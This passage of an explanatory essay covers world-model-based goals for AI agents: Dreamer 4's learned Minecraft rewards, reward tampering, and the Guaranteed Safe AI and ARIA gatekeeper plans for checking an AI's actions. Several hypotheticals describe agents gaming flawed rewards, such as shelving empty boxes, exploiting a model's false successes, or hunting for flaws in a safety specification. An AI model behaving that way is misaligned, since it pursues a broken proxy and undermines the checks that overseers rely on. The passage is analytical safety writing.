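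*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) addresses a related weakness, which is that a representation trained only for prediction may lose physical information the robot needs. Its remedy includes tying the representation to the recorded positions and movements of objects or robots during training. This raised success on all four test tasks compared with a version that learned only to predict and to infer actions. It is a modest form of binding, because the designers choose some physical quantities that the representation must track, but the goals are still given as pictures.

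### Learning rewards for Minecraft

Dreamer 4, developed at Google DeepMind, comes closer to a model-based utility function. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft using only 2,541 hours of recorded play. It never played the game while it was learning. Training had three stages:

1. A network learned to predict how the game would respond to mouse and keyboard actions.
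2. The researchers used events in the recordings to mark when players had completed any of 20 tasks, such as obtaining an item. The system learned to predict these rewards from the states of its model, and to imitate the players' actions.
3. The system practised in imagined games and adjusted its behaviour to increase the rewards it predicted.

The researchers then tested it in 1,000 real games of an hour each, guiding it through the tasks in order. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games and an iron one in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An experienced human player takes about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

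During the third stage, the objective is the expected discounted sum of r̂(state), where r̂ is the predicted reward. This objective is a function of the learned model's states, as Hibbard required. Hibbard proposed matching a written specification to the model, whereas Dreamer 4 learns the connection from examples. Nobody has to locate "diamond" among the model's variables, but the quality of the examples limits how accurate the connection can be.

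Suppose a warehouse robot's recorded rewards came from a sensor that counted all the boxes on a shelf, including empty ones. A network that predicted those rewards perfectly would also predict rewards for empty boxes, so practice in imagination, simulated by the model, would teach the robot to shelve them. Calculating the reward from the model's states would not correct the sensor's mistake. Minecraft avoids much of this problem because its recordings include what players achieved.

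Learning only from recordings gives some protection against tampering. The agent can't alter the recordings, and a false reward during a later game won't retrain the reward predictor. But if the recordings contain no examples of tampering, training doesn't determine what reward the system will predict for tampering.

The model can also produce false successes. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's prediction network on an ordinary sample of play, rather than the sample enriched with successful episodes, to keep it from making over-optimistic predictions. In an earlier Minecraft model called Oasis, large structures appeared after a player had placed only a few blocks. An agent that practised building in that model could learn to place a few blocks and wait for the rest to appear.

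Hibbard's original example concerned dogs that he couldn't see. Dreamer 4 would keep track of an unseen dog only briefly, because its model stays consistent over a context of 9.6 seconds. A dog that left the picture earlier than that might have no counterpart in the model. The finished agent also doesn't calculate utility before each action, as Hibbard's would. It follows the behaviour it learned in training. The objective shapes that training, but the agent need not pursue it while playing.

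Two later systems change what the reward depends on. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) describes a navigation agent whose reward predictor uses both the network's own features and an explicit record of where the agent and its targets are. Designers know what those positions mean, but the predictor still learns from observed rewards. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses a classifier to detect whether an imagined state completes a robot's task. The classifier resembles a utility function for "the task is done", but its errors become errors in the goal. The researchers did not train a reward model in one of their world models because they judged that world model too inaccurate for optimising behaviour.

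### Proofs about a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues (2024) propose using a world model to check an AI's behaviour, whatever goal the AI pursues. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that, according to the model, the AI will satisfy the specification. The verifier might produce a proof of this, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

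Like Hibbard, they want to refer to things that nobody observes directly, because a rule about inputs and outputs may not capture whether someone comes to harm. Hibbard's agent always tries to increase its expected utility, but their specification is a condition that an AI can satisfy completely. Once the AI has done so, it has no reason to keep searching for flaws in the specification.

The proposal ranks world models from level 0, which means no world model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. Dreamer 4's model would belong at level 1, which covers trained simulators that people can't interpret. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the causal models fully, and level 4 requires proof that a model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

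Specifications have a separate scale, from 0 to 7. At level 4, designers write the specification in logic but use neural networks to connect some human concepts to physical states, which raises the binding problem again. A proof that "the patient is healthy" will remain true doesn't help if the network has learned to recognise quiet patients rather than healthy ones.

A guarantee is also only as reliable as the world model. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof about 1,000 steps assures safety with a probability of only 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the chance is at most one in a million, the probability is 99.9%. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or intelligibility. They suggest proving safety for a whole set of possible behaviours for each person. This avoids predicting exactly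 what each person will do, but Hibbard's design needs a detailed model of every person to obtain their scores.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes a plan to demonstrate, in at least one narrow domain, a "gatekeeper" AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had cancelled the selection process for one part of the programme. Its leading idea for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect connections in critical infrastructure.

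In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme, due to end in 2027, would focus first on cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

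Proofs about software are a real use of the method, but they avoid much of the problem that Hibbard left open, because programmers define a program's variables and a specification can refer to them directly. *Containment Verification* (2026) goes further by proving that the software around an AI enforces a boundary whatever action the AI chooses. No one appears to have demonstrated a gatekeeper that uses a learned model of the physical world to prove an AI's actions safe yet. Ammann notes that when machines do more of the proving, more depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.
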